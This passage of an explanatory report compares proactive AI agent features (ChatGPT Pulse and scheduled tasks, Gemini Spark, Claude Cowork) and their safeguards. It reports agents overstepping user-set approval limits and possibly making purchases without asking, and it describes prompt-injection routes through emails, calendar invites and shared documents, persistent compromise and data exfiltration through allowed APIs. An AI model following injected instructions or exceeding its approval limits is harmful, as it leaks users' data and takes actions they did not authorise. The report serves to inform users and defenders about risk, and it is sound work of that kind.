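Other new safeguards also use a model to make checks that would otherwise fall to the user. Before ChatGPT asks for a password, a second model checks the sign-in page for signs of phishing. For organisations, OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes "auto-review", in which a model examines important actions in connected tools before they happen. Checks like these can run overnight, but neither the guide nor the launch post gives figures for how often they miss something.

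OpenAI also appears to have relaxed one of the limits that didn't depend on a user being present. The terminal in ChatGPT agent had tightly restricted network access, but Willison (2026) found in *Understanding ChatGPT Work* that the cloud version of Work can run code with internet access. This makes the product more useful for unattended jobs, but it may also give attackers another way to send data out through injected instructions.

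The old test scores are for a model that OpenAI no longer offers in this form, and they don't measure how well its successors resist attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) described automated testing that uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to find new attacks on its browser agent. ChatGPT Work launched on GPT-5.6, and OpenAI later added prompt-injection results to that model's system card. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), few attacks succeeded when testers put them directly in the chat, but more succeeded when they arrived through tools and outside content. A scheduled task that reads email or browses the web gets most of its material through tools and outside content.

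## ChatGPT Pulse: an assistant that chose its own topics

On 25 September 2025, ten weeks after launching ChatGPT agent, OpenAI released a preview of Pulse, a proactive feature that did research overnight. Pulse took no actions in the user's accounts, and OpenAI left "richer actions" for later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Pulse his favourite ChatGPT feature so far, according to NDTV's *What Is 'Pulse', Sam Altman's Recently-Launched "Favourite" ChatGPT Feature* (2025).

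Few people ever had access to Pulse, which launched in the mobile app for subscribers to the Pro plan, then $200 a month. OpenAI hoped to extend it to Plus subscribers and eventually to everyone. It added Pulse to the web in October but never offered it on other plans. In December the Associated Press (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Altman had written a memo delaying work on Pulse, advertising, and agents for health and shopping. On 17 June 2026 OpenAI gave Pro users 14 days' notice that Pulse would close.

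### The nightly cycle

Pulse required ChatGPT's memory, both its saved facts about the user and its ability to refer to past chats. Each night ChatGPT used this memory to choose topics, then researched them and wrote a card on each. It also drew on the user's reactions to earlier cards, on news and trends, including subjects close to those the user had already explored, and on Gmail and Google Calendar if the user had opted in. Users received five to ten cards a day, according to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing* (2025). They could open a card for more detail, ask a follow-up question or save it as a chat. Cards they left alone disappeared after a day.

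Field (2025), in *OpenAI really, really wants you to start your day with ChatGPT Pulse*, described a demonstration by Christina Kaplan, who led personalisation for ChatGPT. Kaplan planned to go running before a team dinner. Pulse had mapped a route of 45 to 50 minutes that ended near the restaurant, and suggested what to order on a dairy-free diet. Both suggestions needed only information that Kaplan had already given ChatGPT or put in a calendar, but Pulse had connected it without being asked.

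Users could also say what they wanted to see, and OpenAI aimed to cover requests made before 10 p.m. in the next morning's update. Many of the college students who tried Pulse before launch began to find it useful only once they told it what to cover.

### How Pulse differed from a timer

Users can check the result of a scheduled task against the instruction they approved, but Pulse users had no request to check the cards against. They could see that a card was irrelevant, but not which more useful subject ChatGPT had passed over.

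Once a user turned on "Allow proactive activity" for Gmail or Calendar, Pulse also let ChatGPT read that app in the background, without a question to narrow the search. This standing permission to read was broad because anything in a mailbox might suggest a topic. Kaplan told Field that people who had already connected these accounts would still have to agree to this new use.

Turning Pulse off took some care because the switch that disabled it was called "Reference memories in Suggestions". Another switch, "Show Pulse in new chats", only removed Pulse from the main window and left it available in the sidebar.

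### Safety checks without published results

OpenAI's launch post has one sentence on content safety, which says that topics pass through "safety checks" to avoid showing harmful material that violates the company's policies. OpenAI's help page later called these checks "layered" and told users how to report a card. Neither page explains what the layers were, how OpenAI tested them or how often they missed harmful material.

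The post was more open about ordinary mistakes, warning that Pulse might, for example, offer tips for a project the user had already finished. OpenAI kept the Gmail and Calendar connections off by default, a protection that doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

The launch post doesn't mention prompt injection, although Pulse could read email from strangers and did research on the user's behalf. OpenAI had turned off memory in ChatGPT agent to guard against these attacks, but Pulse couldn't work without memory. The difference may have been justified, since the agent could click and type on websites and Pulse was a research feature. But OpenAI didn't describe which tools the overnight research used, so outsiders can't judge how easily an injected instruction could have made Pulse send data out.

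### Minors and people in distress

Field asked whether Pulse could push someone into an echo chamber and reinforce concerning patterns of thought. Kaplan replied that the team had "safety filtrations and restrictions" and that OpenAI's policy and safety teams were looking into it. OpenAI did not provide specifics before Field published.

On 3 October 2025, eight days after Pulse launched, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to recognise signs of distress more accurately, calm the conversation and direct people to crisis services. In 2026, OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* described new ways of evaluating how its models respond to distress. In May that year, OpenAI introduced trusted contacts, people whom ChatGPT may notify if an adult user appears to be at serious risk of suicide.

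These measures respond to what a person writes. A Pulse user might have written nothing for days, so the assistant had to judge their state of mind from older chats. Someone who discussed a frightening diagnosis on Monday may want practical information on Tuesday, or may want a morning without thinking about it. Better recognition of distress would probably help in Monday's chat, but it does less to settle whether the assistant should bring up the diagnosis again on Tuesday.

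OpenAI introduced parental controls four days after Pulse. The controls had no switch for Pulse, but parents could turn off memory, which would also have stopped it. Parents could also set quiet hours when a teenager couldn't use ChatGPT, though OpenAI didn't explain whether background research could continue during those hours. Few teenagers probably had Pulse, given the price of a Pro subscription.

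The gap matters more for the features that followed. As of summer 2026, OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* listed separate switches for voice, image generation and the cloud browser, but none for scheduled tasks or proactive messages. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, which compares adult and teenage accounts feature by feature, doesn't cover unrequested messages either. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?*, which called for broader protection of teenagers, had argued that Pulse would make safe design more important.

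### What an unrequested message can do

A tip for a finished project is a harmless error, but relying on an old plan could be painful in other cases. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT about pregnancy in the spring, loses the baby and never mentions the pregnancy again. Pulse might later show a card about preparing a nursery. A check for policy violations could let the card through because it would break no content policy.

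As with scheduled tasks, rare errors add up. Someone who received five cards a day from launch to closure saw about 1,400. OpenAI published no error rate, so this example assumes that one card in 1,000 was seriously upsetting. If the errors were independent, that person had about a 75% chance of seeing at least one.

A user upset by a card would want its subject never to come up again. Pulse let them give a thumbs-down or write an instruction. OpenAI promised that Pulse would remember feedback, but didn't say whether software blocked a rejected topic or the model just read the feedback and tried to follow it. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) compared twelve open-source projects for AI companions and assistants and found that this distinction matters. In some projects, code enforced a user's refusal to be contacted, while in others only a prompt told the model to respect it,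 and users couldn't tell which from the conversation. Feng and colleagues read the code but didn't run the systems or study commercial products, so their work gives a reason to ask how Pulse handled rejected topics but doesn't show how it did.

A correct card could still expose something private. ChatGPT chose when to display facts that the user had shared with it at a time of their own choosing. In a screenshot in Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse*, Pulse greets "Aleks", mentions a big trip and offers a guide to Heathrow airport. Anyone who can see the screen can learn that Aleks will soon be away from home. The same layout could show a medical condition or a job search. On the web, Pulse could appear in the main window when the user opened a new chat, perhaps on a shared screen at work.

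Deleting cards after a day reduced this exposure. It also made errors harder to trace, because a user who acted on a card they hadn't saved couldn't check its wording later.

There is less evidence on dependence. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* reported OpenAI research that found a correlation between heavy chatbot use and loneliness. That research predates Pulse and doesn't show whether heavy use caused loneliness or the reverse. Feng and colleagues found that companion projects more often used the relationship as a reason to contact someone, while assistants used similar mechanisms to continue a task. Pulse was closer to the assistants. It ran on a daily schedule, and nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that it contacted people because they had stopped writing to it.

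Pulse's design influenced what people paid attention to. A user who approved a card about one subject would tend to see more of it, while the news and trends signal introduced subjects the user hadn't raised. OpenAI wanted to balance familiar topics with new ones but didn't explain how it set that balance. Over months, a small preference for some subjects or sources could affect what a person knew about, and would be hard to notice from any one morning's cards. Commercial pressure was at least weaker than in most feeds, since the Pro plan had no ads.

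### The case for a short, read-only digest

Pulse gave the assistant little power to cause harm compared with the other features OpenAI was building. It was a read-only digest, so the user could ignore a bad card. It also ran once a day, so an outsider's email could not start extra runs, as it can with an event-triggered task.

Samir Ahmed, the technical lead, told Field that OpenAI had designed Pulse so that it wouldn't keep people scrolling. Each edition closed with a message that there was nothing more that day. A short list limits the time people lose to a poor selection, but whoever selects it still has influence, and people may read six cards more carefully than sixty.

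Users disagreed about whether Pulse chose topics well. A writer for Fast Company Middle East received a card about a relevant bot security report on the morning it came out. A Tom's Guide reviewer, in *This is hands down the worst new AI tool of 2025*, found Pulse "more creepy than useful" and objected to paying for a flight reminder that a calendar would give for free. These are two people's experiences, and they may differ partly because of their work. An assistant has more to find each night for a journalist who follows a fast-moving subject than for someone with little news beyond a flight.

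Even harmless cards take time to read. At 30 seconds each, five to ten cards a day add up to 15 to 30 hours a year. An accurate digest can therefore leave people worse off if it tells them what they already know.

### When an assistant should take the initiative

Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, separate three things that a proactive assistant has to get right:

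- **Task capability** is finding a real need and doing the work correctly.
- **Temporal allocation** is using computing power when it is free and having results ready when the user needs them.
- **Trust** is the user's confidence in the agent and willingness to rely on it.

They estimate trust partly through *intervention depth*, or how much a user lets the agent do. An agent can *prepare* material without showing it, *suggest* something for the user to review, or *execute* an action without further confirmation. Pulse prepared cards overnight and offered them as suggestions in the morning.

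To compare designs, Oh and colleagues propose maximising a weighted sum:

λ_TC·S_TC + λ_TA·S_TA + λ_TR·S_TR

Each S is a design's score on task capability (TC), temporal allocation (TA) or trust (TR). The weights λ are positive and add up to 1. Because the scores are added, a high score in one area can make up for a low score in another. With equal weights, an agent that scores 90 for capability, 60 for timing and 30 for trust gets the same total, 60, as one that scores 60 on all three. Many users would not consider the two equally good.

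Proactivity-Gym, a test environment, tests an agent in ten scenarios, each covering 7 to 10 simulated days of work or everyday life. Each scenario has three versions of the user, who differ in how much they let the agent do. A language model simulates the user, and its reactions affect what happens next. The agent gets some explicit requests but must also infer unstated needs from earlier conversations and postpone work that competes with something urgent. In some cases the need has already passed, and the agent should do nothing.

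Oh and colleagues tested nine models with three harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent, in 23 combinations. They ran each scenario three times per version of the user, which comes to 90 runs for a full set. The strongest model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5:

| Measure | What earns a high score | Claude Opus 5 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task capability | Meeting requests, finding further needs and doing useful work | 65.1 out of 100 | Lower |
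| Temporal allocation | Doing urgent work first and postponing work that competes with it | 51.7% | Below 20% |
| Intervention depth | Going as far as the user wants, and no further | 52.4% | 39% to 51% |

Agents that did better work were not reliably better at timing or restraint. Task capability correlated only weakly with temporal allocation (0.31) and intervention depth (0.34). The main tests ran with the models' reasoning switched off. When Oh and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol at the highest reasoning effort, its capability score rose from 50.0 to 58.9, but its trust scores levelled off.

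Language models were also poor at judging the problem. When asked to rate how far a user would trust the agent, they scored Claude Opus 5 at 4.72 out of 5 for being understandable and 4.60 for seeming competent, even though it matched the user's preferred depth only about half the time. Their ratings followed task capability (0.70) much more closely than they followed that match. A developer who relies on a model to grade a proactive feature could therefore approve one that oversteps.

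Pulse didn't have to decide when to work, because OpenAI fixed its schedule, or whether to suggest an action or carry it out, which were two of the hardest decisions in these tests. It still had to work out what the user needed. Oh and colleagues did not test Pulse, and their scores don't cover GPT-6 Astra, the newer model behind OpenAI's dots.

They also asked 30 students and professionals to judge 14 written scenarios. In one, a user tells an agent to get confirmation before adding any study session to the calendar. The agent asks on the second day, but on the fourth it adds a session without asking, in a free slot and with every detail correct. When agents overstepped after behaving as the user wanted, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale. When agents went back to following the user's preferences, trust rose by only 1.27. In one sequence, trust began at 4.43, fell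 after the agent overstepped, and recovered only to 3.43, even though participants considered the agent's final action appropriate.

The participants strongly favoured overnight work. They accepted correct help in only 26.7% of cases when it competed with what the user was doing, but in 97.8% when the agent worked during the user's inactive hours, even if the result needed correcting the next morning. When immediate help would take ten minutes to review and threatened no deadline, 64.4% still preferred to have it later. These results are good evidence for Pulse's timing but weaker evidence for Pulse as a whole, because the participants were judging help for fictional users with definite work to do, rather than reading guesses about their own lives every morning for nine months.

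### Why OpenAI retired Pulse

OpenAI said that proactive features work best when they are personalised, action-oriented and easy to steer. In December 2025 it had moved the controls for scheduled tasks into Pulse, and it reported strong engagement with tasks there. It concluded that people valued a dedicated place for proactive work, and moved daily updates into scheduled tasks. OpenAI gave no usage figures and didn't mention cost, so its explanation is hard to check.

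This fits what the students had said before launch, that Pulse became more useful as people gave it more instructions. Those instructions also left Pulse choosing fewer of its own topics. OpenAI's wish for something more "action-oriented" is riskier, because the scheduled tasks that replaced Pulse can do more than show a card.

OpenAI suggested that former Pulse users ask ChatGPT for daily suggestions based on their past chats and emails. In the OpenAI forum thread *What has ChatGPT Pulse done to help you?*, a user shared a longer prompt from Justin Bleuel of the ChatGPT team for an 8 a.m. briefing of four to six relevant items, drawn from chats, memories and, where available, Gmail and Calendar. ChatGPT still picks the topics, but the user can now read the instruction, change it and add a topic to avoid. OpenAI didn't say in its notice whether the safety checks on Pulse topics also apply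 to these briefings.

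## Gemini: from scheduled actions to Spark

Google added scheduling to Gemini in June 2025, about five months after OpenAI's Tasks beta. The first version, called scheduled actions, ran a saved prompt at a set time. Gemini Spark, the agent Google announced in May 2026, can also respond to an incoming email or a news event, edit files and use websites.

### Scheduled actions

Gemini users could create a scheduled action by asking for something at a particular time or by making an existing prompt recurring. In the launch post of 6 June, *Plan ahead with scheduled actions in the Gemini app*, Citron (2025) suggested a morning summary of the user's calendar and unread email, five blog ideas every Monday, and a summary of an awards show the day after. The short, four-paragraph post covers uses and eligible plans but not errors, privacy or other risks.

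The feature was for paying subscribers and some business and education customers. At launch, 9to5Google reported a limit of ten active scheduled actions per user, the same as in ChatGPT's beta. The wider rollout came on 1 July, according to Android Authority's *Gemini now lets you schedule tasks ahead of time* (2025).

Google's help page, *Schedule actions in Gemini Apps*, warns that a notification may appear while the phone is locked, depending on the user's settings. If the notification shows any of Gemini's text, a summary of unread email could be visible to anyone nearby. Google also told users that a location-based action would keep using the place where they created it. Someone who asks for weekly restaurant tips during a trip to Rome will keep getting tips for Rome after flying home.

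Citron's examples all end in a message to the user, so the failure to mention risk mattered little at the time. Google still offers scheduled actions in ordinary Gemini chats, separately from Spark's schedules.

### Spark's launch and availability

Google announced Spark on 19 May 2026 in *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help*. Spark runs on Google's servers, so it can keep working after the user closes a laptop or locks a phone. Google's examples included checking monthly card statements for hidden subscription fees and turning meeting notes scattered across emails and chats into a finished document.

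On the same day, Google introduced Daily Brief, which resembles ChatGPT Pulse. Once a user opts in, Daily Brief looks through their connected apps in the background, picks out what seems urgent and suggests next steps. Spark relies more on the user, who describes a task and decides when it should run.

Spark went first to testers and then to US subscribers on Ultra, Google's most expensive AI plan. Sharma (2026) reported in *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access* that by 24 July, Google was extending it to US subscribers on the cheaper Pro plan and to Ultra subscribers worldwide. The exceptions were the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Nigeria.

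In October, Google moved Spark to the Gemini app's home screen under a button labelled "Task" (Kerns, 2026, *Assigning tasks to Gemini just got a little easier*). On 17 November it made the feature, by then called Tasks, free in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India (Woodward, 2026, *Put Gemini to work for you*). The Gemini app has more than a billion monthly users, according to *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026), so a very large number of people could now use an agent that had previously required payment.

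The November update also let users in all but five US states ask Gemini to call businesses. Steele (2026) reported in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses* that Woodward asked it to book a car service, and it called two dealerships and found a time that suited his calendar. Gemini told the dealerships that it was an AI. The user has to settle most of the decision before the call, because an agent can't easily keep a receptionist waiting overnight for approval of an appointment, the way it can leave a web form open until the user returns.

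### Three kinds of schedule

Google offers three ways to start a Spark task automatically:

| Schedule | What starts the task | Google's example |
|---|---|---|
| Time-based | A set time, once or as often as every hour | Review email, calendar and files at 7 a.m. and suggest priorities |
| Gmail monitor | An email that matches a Gmail filter | When a manager emails an action item, help with it and draft a reply |
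| Topic monitor | An event in areas such as news, finance, sport or local events | When someone announces a new food pop-up in the city, email the details and suggest a time to go |

A Gmail monitor is an event-triggered task. As with ChatGPT's Gmail trigger, an outsider can start it by sending an email that matches the filter. A topic monitor resembles ChatGPT's monitoring tasks but can begin further work when it finds something. It also has to determine whether the event has happened. Someone who publishes a false announcement might be able to trigger the monitor without knowing the user's email address.

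Google warns that monitors are poorly suited to data that changes quickly or to urgent tasks, such as buying tickets the moment they go on sale. Even time-based schedules run only at about the chosen time, and heavy traffic can delay them.

Each user can have 50 active schedules, and up to 15 tasks can run at once. Fifty hourly schedules would produce 1,200 runs a day, over three times the 360 available to a ChatGPT Pro user with fifteen hourly tasks. Few people are likely to reach that number, because Gemini also limits each user's computing use and skips schedules once the user hits the limit.

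A schedule also doesn't run if 15 tasks, the maximum, are already running when it comes due. In the worst case, a user who set all 50 schedules for 7 a.m. could miss 35 runs that morning. Google doesn't explain in its help pages whether a task waiting for the user's approval counts as running. If it does, a few unanswered approval requests over a weekend could keep other schedules from starting.

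Users can test a time-based schedule with a "Run now" button before leaving it to run alone. They can also pause individual schedules or turn Spark off, which pauses them all. When they turn Spark back on, the paused schedules resume automatically. Someone who turned Spark off after a mistake may want to check the list of schedules before turning it back on, because the faulty one may also resume.

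### Local and remote browsers

Spark can browse the web through Chrome on the user's computer or through a remote browser on Google's servers. In local Chrome, it can reach every site where the user is signed in. With permission, it can also sign in using passwords saved in the browser. Local browsing only works while the computer is awake, and if the computer becomes unavailable during a task, Spark may switch to the remote browser.

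The remote browser suits unattended runs better because it doesn't depend on the user's computer. When a website asks for a password, the task stops until the user takes over and signs in. Google then saves the browser's cookies for later sessions, so after a user signs in to a shop once, later runs may be able to use that account overnight without another sign-in.

According to Google's help page, Spark will ask for confirmation each time a task involves browsing in local Chrome. The page doesn't specify whether a recurring task needs confirmation for every run or only the first. If every run needs it, a nightly price check would stall until the user confirmed it in the morning.

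If the user presses "Stop" in Chrome's side panel, Spark stops browsing there but then tries to work out how to continue. It may move to the remote browser, use a different tool or give up. To cancel the task, the user has to press a separate "Stop" button in Spark's text box. A person who is watching could press the wrong one and think the task had ended.

### The promise to ask first

At launch, Google described Spark as "designed to ask you first" before high-stakes actions such as spending money or sending emails. In the morning digest example from the first section, Spark should therefore draft the reply to the supplier at 7 a.m. but wait for the user's approval before sending it.

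Google is more cautious on Spark's main help page. It ranks active supervision above every other protection, says Spark's safeguards aren't intended to replace it, and warns that offline users may be unable to stop a mistake. Google used some of the same wording to stress supervision in *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, the help page for an earlier agent.

*Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026), however, told Australians in July that Spark gets work done "even while you're sleeping", then repeated Google's promise to ask first in the next paragraph. Users can't actively supervise an agent while they sleep, so those who use Spark as advertised give up the protection that Google ranks highest.

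The promise and the warning don't strictly contradict each other. If Spark reliably asks before every purchase and email, those actions are only delayed while the user sleeps. The supervision advice would then matter for cases where Spark should have asked but didn't, and for actions that Google doesn't consider high-stakes.

It is hard to judge how often the first happens, because neither Google's launch post nor its help page includes an approval rate for Spark like the one OpenAI published for ChatGPT agent.

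Google gives more detail about lower-stakes actions. The help page lists "modifying your data" among the actions that may need confirmation, and Spark always needs approval before it edits a shared document. But it can make bulk changes to a user's private to-do list in Google Tasks without approval. Spark can also reschedule or cancel calendar events, which may affect everyone invited, and Google doesn't specify whether that counts as a high-stakes action.

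The Australian post suggests that Google expects Spark to make some changes without asking for approval. In one sample schedule, Spark finds local events every Friday at 8 a.m., adds them to a document, and puts any it highly recommends in the calendar. Another adds each new travel booking to a spreadsheet "automatically". These schedules would save little effort if Spark needed approval each time. Mistakes would also do little damage, since a user can delete an unwanted event from a private calendar in seconds. In other examples, such as replies to customer enquiries, Spark only writes a draft for the user to review.

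Google's advice on sensitive information is harder to follow. Google tells users to avoid schedules that use information they find sensitive, and to be extra watchful when Spark uses connected apps such as Google Workspace, which includes Gmail. Yet its own example of a time-based schedule reads the user's email, calendar and files every morning. Most inboxes contain something private, such as a message from a doctor or a bank. A user who took the advice literally would limit Spark's schedules to public topics and lose much of what Google promotes the product for.

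### A leaked warning about purchases

Five days before the launch, Android Authority's *Google's upcoming 'Gemini Spark' could soon book your flights* (2026) described a leaked Spark welcome screen, which warned that the agent might sometimes share sensitive information with third parties or make purchases without asking.

The warning could be consistent with the launch promise, since Google may have designed Spark to ask but expected it to fail occasionally. But the screen came from an unreleased version, and Android Authority paraphrased the warning instead of printing it in full, so it is better evidence of Google's concerns before launch than of how Spark behaves now. The later help page lists purchases among the actions that need confirmation, but still warns that Spark can share personal details with the websites it visits.

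### Which safeguards work overnight

Google's safeguards for Spark include several that need no user, and some that are little use without one:

| Safeguard | What happens when nobody is there |
|---|---|
| Asking before certain actions, such as sending messages, buying things or submitting forms | Spark can ask, but only the user can answer |
| Handing over the browser for passwords or payment details | The task waits for the user |
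| Showing the plan, progress and files used | The user can read them afterwards |
| Refusing prohibited requests | Still works |
| Restricting browsing to relevant sites and actions | Still works |
| Filtering out prompt injections and blocking dangerous websites | Still works |
| Running each account's tasks on a separate virtual machine | Still works |
| A spending cap | Still works if the user set one beforehand |

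Google has explained how some of these protections work for its agent in Chrome. The main model reads a web page and proposes the next action. Because a prompt injection in the page could mislead that model, a second model checks whether the action fits what the user asked for. Google isolates the second model from untrusted content so that an injection can't reach it directly. Chrome also limits the agent to sites relevant to the task. These checks should cover Spark when it uses local Chrome, but it is less clear whether they extend to the remote browser.

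The limit on sites would stop Spark from opening the user's bank site while booking a restaurant. It helps less if the restaurant's own page contains the attack, because the booking involves that page and may require Spark to share the user's name and phone number.

The virtual machine, a simulated computer reserved for one account, helps keep one customer's data away from another's. Google isolates it at the hardware level, and its security teams regularly try to break in, according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026). These protections don't stop Spark from deleting the wrong file in an account the user has connected.

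The spending cap is simple and probably the most useful of these overnight. If Spark misreads a request or fails to ask before buying, the cap still limits the loss. Google has no equivalent cap for emails or calendar changes, where harm is harder to quantify.

If Spark makes a mistake in a Workspace app, the user can follow a link from its confirmation message and correct the change by hand. That works for a badly edited document, as long as the user notices the mistake, but not for a sent email.

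### Prompt injection without a user's question

Google warns on Spark's help page that hidden instructions in a website, email or document could lead Spark to publish private information or forward the user's emails to an outside service.

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that instructions planted in a calendar invitation or email could manipulate Gemini when the user later asked about their events or messages. Google responded with a "high-priority effort" to fix the problems and added several layers of defence, according to a statement reproduced by Evoke Security (2025).

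In that attack, the planted text had no effect until the user asked Gemini a question. A scheduled task that reviews the calendar at 7 a.m. will open the invitation without the user asking anything. Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, wrote in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection may be possible without any direct input from the user, and that it isn't a problem a company can "solve" and move on from.

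An attack on Spark could also outlast the run it began in. Spark has a remote computer for running code, and Google saves data there between sessions. Google warns on its help page that an injected command could install compromised software and keep sending data out. Someone running a single task might notice something odd and clear the computer, but a daily task could keep running on the same compromised computer for weeks. Google advises users to delete the saved browser and code data in Spark's settings, but they would have to suspect a problem or do this routinely.

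### What Google's model card covers

Google publishes model cards, its equivalent of system cards. The one closest to Spark's launch is *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), from Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division. Google introduced that model on the same day as Spark and said Spark ran on Gemini 3.5.

According to the card, Google DeepMind ran automated tests for prohibited content and found the model safer overall than its predecessor, Gemini 3 Flash. Specialist teams also tested it by hand and found no "egregious concerns". To assess the most severe risks, which Google's safety framework covers, the company relied largely on tests of another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It judged 3.5 Flash unlikely to reach any of the framework's danger thresholds and ran additional tests of the model's hacking ability.

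The card doesn't mention Spark, schedules or unattended runs. It includes strong scores for agent work, such as 78.4% on OSWorld-Verified, which tests whether an agent can complete tasks on a computer. That test doesn't measure whether the agent stops to ask permission. The card has no results for prompt injection or for how often the model asks before acting, the two most useful measures in OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent.

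Google DeepMind recommends Gemini 3.5 Flash for "multi-week enterprise processes", which no one could watch from start to finish. The model's card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for limitations and to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card for risks and safeguards. The card for a later model, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, refers readers back to 3.5 Flash for more on its limitations. This avoids repetition between similar models, but someone who wants to know whether a Spark schedule is safe to leave alone has to read through several cards that describe models rather than Spark itself.

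A non-exhaustive search found no safety report on Spark itself. The help page comes closest. It covers supervision, offline schedules and prompt injection, but it contains warnings and no test results.

Free users now get Gemini 4 Hydrogen, so the scores for 3.5 Flash no longer apply to the model they use. When Google made that change in November, Woodward said the company had tested tasks extensively but hadn't eliminated every mistake, and asked users to report problems with a thumbs-down. If a task runs overnight, users can do that only after they have found the mistake.

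## Claude Cowork: scheduled tasks with written advice on unattended use

Google tells Spark users to keep sensitive information out of their schedules. Anthropic goes further with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. It advises people not to schedule certain kinds of work at all, although the software mostly lets them.

### From an open laptop to the cloud

Anthropic added scheduled tasks to Cowork on 25 February 2026, six weeks after the product's first preview. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), its Chrome extension had offered recurring browser tasks since November 2025, but Cowork could also work with local files and connected apps.

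At first, a task ran only if the computer was awake and the Claude Desktop app was open. Otherwise Cowork skipped the run and caught up once the user woke the computer and opened the app, as TechRadar's *Good new for forgetful workers* reported. If someone scheduled a digest for 7 a.m. but didn't open their laptop and the app until 9, the task would run at 9, when they were there to watch it.

*Using Cowork Safely*, an independent summary of Anthropic's guidance from that period, calls this requirement "a constraint, not a safety property". This is fair because a desktop left on overnight would run the task at seven with nobody in the room. For laptop owners, though, it probably kept many runs within working hours, whether or not Anthropic intended this.

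Anthropic began removing the constraint on 7 July, when it started moving Cowork to its own servers. It announced in *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* that scheduled tasks could run "with no device online". People could still choose to run Cowork on their own computers, according to TechRadar's *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web*.

On 6 October Anthropic removed that choice for individual subscribers on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans. *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* says that new tasks run in the cloud, scheduled tasks created on a computer move there automatically, and users can't switch back. It refers people who want to keep new tasks on their computer to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

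Suppose a user set up a 7 a.m. task in March, knowing that it would wait for the laptop to open. After the move, the same task can run while the laptop is shut. Anthropic shows a notice to people who had kept Cowork on their own computer, but they would have to work out for themselves which old tasks to review. Anthropic's help pages also disagree on the details. The *Claude Cowork architecture overview* still lists scheduled tasks from before 6 October as running locally.

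A version of the old limit still applies in some organisations. If a member sets up a task by hand and picks a local folder, the "Require this computer" setting turns on, and the task runs only while the computer is awake and the app is open.

### What isolation protects

In return, users got stronger isolation. Each cloud session runs in an environment that Anthropic destroys when the session ends. That environment cannot reach the user's home or company network, and the credentials for connected apps never enter it. The local version ran Claude's code in a virtual machine, but it read and wrote files and fetched web pages directly on the user's computer.

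Deleting the environment also makes it harder for compromised software to survive from one run to the next, which it could do on Spark's remote computer. But Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* argues that scheduled tasks can still make a one-time prompt injection persistent. For example, if an attacker plants an instruction in a shared document that a task reads every morning, Claude will encounter it on every run, even though each run starts in a fresh environment.

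Since August, Claude has saved information from cloud tasks to its memory and used it in later work. A false statement saved during one run could therefore affect later runs, although Anthropic's pages on Cowork don't report any such case.

Anthropic acknowledges that isolation limits where Claude's code runs but not what Claude can read or do. An assistant that is allowed to send email can give a supplier the wrong delivery date as easily from a server as from a laptop. Anthropic let Claude send email through Microsoft 365 on the same day it launched cloud runs, provided an organisation's administrators had enabled this.

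Limits on network access also have gaps. They don't cover web searches, page fetches or connected apps. VentureBeat described an attack, tested by the security firm PromptArmor, in which a prompt injection made Claude send private data out through Anthropic's API, which the sandbox allowed. That test predates the cloud version, and Anthropic may have closed the route, but data could leave through any allowed address that accepts it.

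Shutting down the computer used to prevent a scheduled run. Scheduled tasks now run in the cloud, so a shutdown only blocks their access to local files. While the desktop app is open, they can still read and write in connected folders.

### Three approval modes

Cowork has three modes that set when Claude must ask before it acts. In "Manually approve" (Manual), Claude pauses for the user to allow or deny the action. In "Automatically approve" (Auto), Claude checks each action for problems, such as data leaving the account or a prompt injection, and blocks anything it judges unsafe. In "Skip all approvals" (Skip), Claude neither asks nor checks.

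Users can also set permissions for individual tools in their *connectors*, Anthropic's name for connected apps. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* explains how these settings combine with the modes:

| Tool setting | Manual | Auto | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Claude uses the tool | Claude uses the tool with no safety review, unless the connector marks it as destructive | Claude uses the tool |
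| Needs approval | Claude asks | Claude uses the tool unless the review flags the action | Claude uses the tool |
| Always ask | Claude asks | Claude asks | Claude asks |
| Blocked | Claude can't use the tool | Claude can't use the tool | Claude can't use the tool |

As the first row shows, a tool set to "Always allow" gets less scrutiny in Auto mode than one set to "Needs approval", because "Always allow" skips the safety review as well as the prompt. A user might choose "Always allow" for sending email because they are tired of prompts in Manual mode. If they later switch to Auto for its safety review, that review won't cover their email. It would be safer to set the tool back to "Needs approval", which causes few interruptions in Auto mode.

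The exception for destructive tools depends on how the connector labels them. Anthropic's example is a tool that deletes data. Sending an email deletes nothing, so a connector might not label its email tool as destructive, even though the user can't take a sent email back.

Auto is becoming the default for new conversations on every paid plan except Enterprise, which defaults to Manual. Anthropic warns that Auto's review can miss risky actions. When the review blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer method or asks the user, and after repeated blocks it returns to asking about each step. This works well when the user is at the screen, but Anthropic doesn't explain what happens if Claude starts asking about each step partway through an unattended run.

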